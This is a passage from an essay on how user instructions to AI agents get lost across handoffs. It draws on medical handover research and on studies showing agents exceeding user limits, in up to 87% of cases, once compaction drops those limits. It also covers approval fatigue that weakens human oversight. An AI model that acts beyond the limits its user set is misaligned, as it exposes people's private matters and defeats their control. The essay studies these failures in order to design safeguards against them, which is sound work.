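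The people who can most easily prevent the loss of a directive don't suffer from it. Mr. Hale gets the breathing tube, while the hospital that didn't send his order may never hear about it. Ms. Nair has to apologise to eleven tenants, while her vendor loses very little. A duty on the sender therefore needs a penalty to enforce it, just as Global Privacy Control needed a penalty for websites.

But if only the sender had a duty, nobody would be responsible at the last moment when the directive could still matter. The receiver should also have to check a short list of agreed places before taking a step that can't be undone, if there is time. The receiver should be liable for failing to check those places, but not for missing a directive that was somewhere else. In an emergency, a crew might have time only to check the patient's papers and make one call to a registry.

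For agents, one company often runs the sender, the receiver and the store, so it can meet all three duties with little effort. Restoring a rule's exact words after each compaction, as Chen did, adds very little text. A vendor that runs all three would have a hard time arguing that its user should have noticed the rule was gone.

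## Checks at a transfer, and one directive followed through four of them

A law can make a hospital or a vendor responsible for passing on a directive, but someone still has to check that it arrived. Clinicians have tried a standard form and a standard conversation for this.

In 2008, 26 nursing homes and a hospital in Akron, Ohio, introduced a common transfer form. Nursing home staff had to state whether the resident had an advance directive and attach a copy of any do-not-resuscitate order. Researchers who compared charts found that the nursing home's and hospital's records agreed about directives for 66.6% of patients before the change and 79% afterwards.

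Staff used the form for only about half of the transfers, so it might have done better with more use. The improvement came between the emergency department and the wards. Disagreement between the nursing home and the emergency department rose slightly, even though the form was meant for that step. There was no comparison hospital, and the later patients tended to be older and sicker, so the 12-point rise is a rough guide to what a form can do. Rates of intubation and tube feeding didn't change.

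### I-PASS and read-back

I-PASS is a routine for doctors who hand over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, a form of read-back, the receiver states what they have understood and the sender corrects any mistakes.

Suppose a doctor tells a colleague that Mr. Hale has a chest infection and doesn't want a tube. The colleague replies, "So no feeding tube, but we intubate if he gets worse." Read-back works here because the first doctor knows that Mr. Hale refused intubation and can correct the mistake on the spot. A sender who had never heard of the refusal would confirm an incomplete handover.

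*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports the main trial, at nine hospitals that train children's doctors in the United States and Canada. Nurses searched records and incident reports for the six months before the programme and the six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Doctors then classified each case without knowing which period it came from.

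| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Better handovers shouldn't affect the last row, which hardly changed. If the nurses had simply searched less thoroughly in the second period, it would probably have fallen too. The handovers also took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

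Still, The Hospitalist (2015) points out that a before-and-after study can't prove what caused the change. The programme also included workshops, posters and observation by senior doctors, so the trial doesn't show how much read-back contributed.

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and O'Toole, 2022) describes a later study at 32 hospitals. The share of spoken handovers in which the receiver gave a good synthesis rose from 31% to 83%. According to Patient Safety Solutions, major harm linked to handovers fell by 47.1%, but this figure comes from reports by the trainee doctors themselves, who knew about the programme. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports that written handovers were still better after 18 months, but that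 readmissions did not change significantly.

These studies looked at errors in general, so they are only indirect evidence about directives. They also show how much depends on people keeping up the routine. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this dependence the programme's most evident limitation and cites a study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96%. Keeping up the routine should be less of a problem for agents, because software can run a check at every transfer.

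### One instruction, and the first transfer

Mr. Teague, another invented user, needs an operation and hasn't decided how much to tell his employer. His agent is arranging the hospital dates, the insurance and his leave. He types, "Show me the draft before you send anything to my employer."

The software records the rule in the eight fields suggested for Ms. Nair's, and he confirms the record. In the rule's scope, "my employer" covers his manager, the personnel department and an outside company that handles the firm's leave requests, so the record lists all their addresses. The software stores the record outside the conversation.

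After the agent has spent a morning on insurance forms, compaction leaves it with a summary that might include "Next: email personnel the surgery dates" and nothing about a draft. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that agents never exceeded their limits when the summary kept those limits, but exceeded them in up to 87% of cases when the summary left them out.

Mr. Teague's words are probably still on the computer. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that an agent can keep its full history in storage but doesn't work from it after compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) adds that an agent unaware of what was removed has little reason to look for it. Telling the agent where to look may not help much. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and put its location in the summary, and task scores were no better than with the summary alone. They didn't measure whether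 the file helped agents keep rules.

Ordinary code can do the check at this step without a model. It looks for his exact sentence in the new context and copies it from the store if it is missing. If the code can't open the store, the agent can continue with the insurance forms, but the mail tool should hold all outgoing messages, because the list of the employer's addresses is in the store too.

### A second agent

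The main agent now asks a second agent to agree the dates with everyone involved. The second agent receives only a written brief, which could omit the rule or weaken it to "he likes to see important emails". The brief could also include his exact words but omit that the leave company acts for his employer, and code that looked only for those words would pass it.

Read-back could catch the mistake. Before the second agent gets access to the mail tool, it lists the people it plans to write to and the messages it will hold for approval. Software compares this list with the addresses in the record. If the agent plans to email the leave company directly, the software adds the missing addresses to the brief and asks for a new list. If the new list also fails the check, the agent can write drafts but gets no access to the mail tool.

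None of the agent experiments described earlier tested read-back, so the idea that it would help here is a guess based on medicine. An agent could also read the rule back correctly and then break it, so the mail tool should check each recipient again when the agent tries to send.

### A new session, then a new vendor

The next morning Mr. Teague opens a new session and types, "Tell everyone the operation has moved to the 14th." The agent receives its instruction files and the results of a memory search, which may well not include the rule about drafts.

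The software should load every active rule from a list, instead of searching for them, and compare the number loaded with the number in the store. If the store has three rules and the session has two, the agent tells him that one is missing. It can draft the messages about the new date, but it sends none until the counts match or he approves each one.

Some months later he moves to another company's assistant. He can copy his rules over as text, but the old mail tool's checks don't transfer. The old assistant might leave the rule out of its export, or the new one might save it as "prefers to review work emails". A digital signature on the rule wouldn't by itself prevent either mistake.

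Neither company has both versions, so Mr. Teague has to compare them himself. The new product can make this easier by showing each rule it has saved next to the text it came from. He can also test the rule before he connects his main mailbox. To do this, he connects a spare email account, lists a second address of his own as his employer's, and asks the agent to send a note to that address. If the note arrives before he has seen a draft, the test has failed, and he should leave his main mailbox disconnected until he has fixed the rule.

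### The arithmetic of four transfers

Suppose Mr. Teague's transfers had none of these checks, and each one kept his directive with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The directive would survive all four transfers with probability *p*⁴. The rates below come from single compactions in the real coding sessions described earlier.

| Kind of instruction | Kept at each transfer | Survives four transfers |
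| --- | --- | --- |
| What to build | 0.94 | 78% |
| All kinds together | 0.81 | 43% |
| How to work | 0.64 | 17% |

His rule is about how to work, so the last row fits it best. But this is only an illustration. A rate measured for compaction may be quite wrong for a change of vendor, and real transfers aren't independent, since a rule that seems important enough for one summary is more likely to get into the next.

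In the long coding runs by Salle and colleagues, simple multiplication would have greatly exaggerated the loss of rules. The first summary kept about 69% of the rules on average. If every later summary had independently kept 69% of what remained, less than 3% would have been left by the tenth. About 36% were actually left, even though the models that dropped the most rules probably wrote most of the later summaries.

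Re-reading the original words from the store at each transfer stops losses from compounding, because a failure at the second transfer then doesn't affect the third. If each transfer has an 81% chance of preserving the rule, the chance that the rule is present after the fourth is also 81%, compared with 43% when each copy is made from the previous one.

The rule could still be missing for one stage, and an agent could send an email in that time. Copying the rule's words with ordinary code should bring the rate at which it survives each transfer much closer to 1. The store then becomes the weak point, because a mistake there will reach every agent.

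### Approvals that users don't read

Mr. Teague's rule protects him only if he reads the drafts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and included one request to run a clearly dangerous command in each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

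The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users do. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on.

Evidence from outside the company supports this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 107 of them answered questions about permission requests. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

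*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, and they left 22% fewer comments per review. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Over roughly the same period, though, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

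Asking less often doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one at a time. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time.

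| | Approved every action | Set standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 66.8% |
| Excessive actions blocked overall | 59.6% | 39.6% |

The people with standing rules saw fewer requests but approved more of the actions they should have questioned, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison of approval rates is slightly unfair, because people who chose "never" didn't see those requests, which left more permissive people to answer them. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the standing rules group. Even so, the lower share of actions blocked overall is a warning for Mr. Teague, whose rule is an "ask" rule.

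He could add a "never" rule for anything he is sure he doesn't want, such as telling his employer the diagnosis. A check for that rule would work even when he wasn't paying attention, although a model would have to judge whether a vaguely worded email revealed the diagnosis.

### Asking fewer and better questions

The checks at each transfer should run without Mr. Teague noticing, and he should hear only about failures the software can't repair. The agent can write to the hospital without asking him. Before it writes to his employer, it should ask for his approval and show him the recipient and the full text, because he can't judge a request that names only the mail tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them and automatic approval to 80, with some reports in both groups.

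People seem to pay more attention to a whole plan than to a single step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. So the agent could show Mr. Teague the day's three emails to his employer together, as long as he can read and reject each one separately.

Limiting what an agent can reach also reduces how many questions it asks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that running Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, cut permission requests by 84%. A sandbox is less useful for email, which has to leave the computer.

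An organisation with many reviewers can test whether they still read what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, or tracking whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much. A vendor could hardly plant errors in Mr. Teague's letters to his employer, but it could notice that he had approved a two-page draft in one second and ask him to look again.

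### Keeping the rule private

Passing Mr. Teague's rule to every agent can reveal things he wants to keep private. If the leave company's agent requests his standing instructions and gets the full record, his employer may learn that he has something to hide. The reason for a rule is often more sensitive than the rule itself, so the store should keep the reason in a separate field and share it only with agents that need it.

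His own vendor's agents can receive his exact words. An outside agent, such as the hospital's booking system, usually needs only a narrower instruction. His agent could tell it, "Send any change of date to this address and nowhere else," which doesn't mention his employer. The read-back would cover only that sentence. If the booking system can't confirm it, his agent should call the hospital's staff or ask him to call, because once the system has his employer's address, nothing on his side can stop it from writing there.
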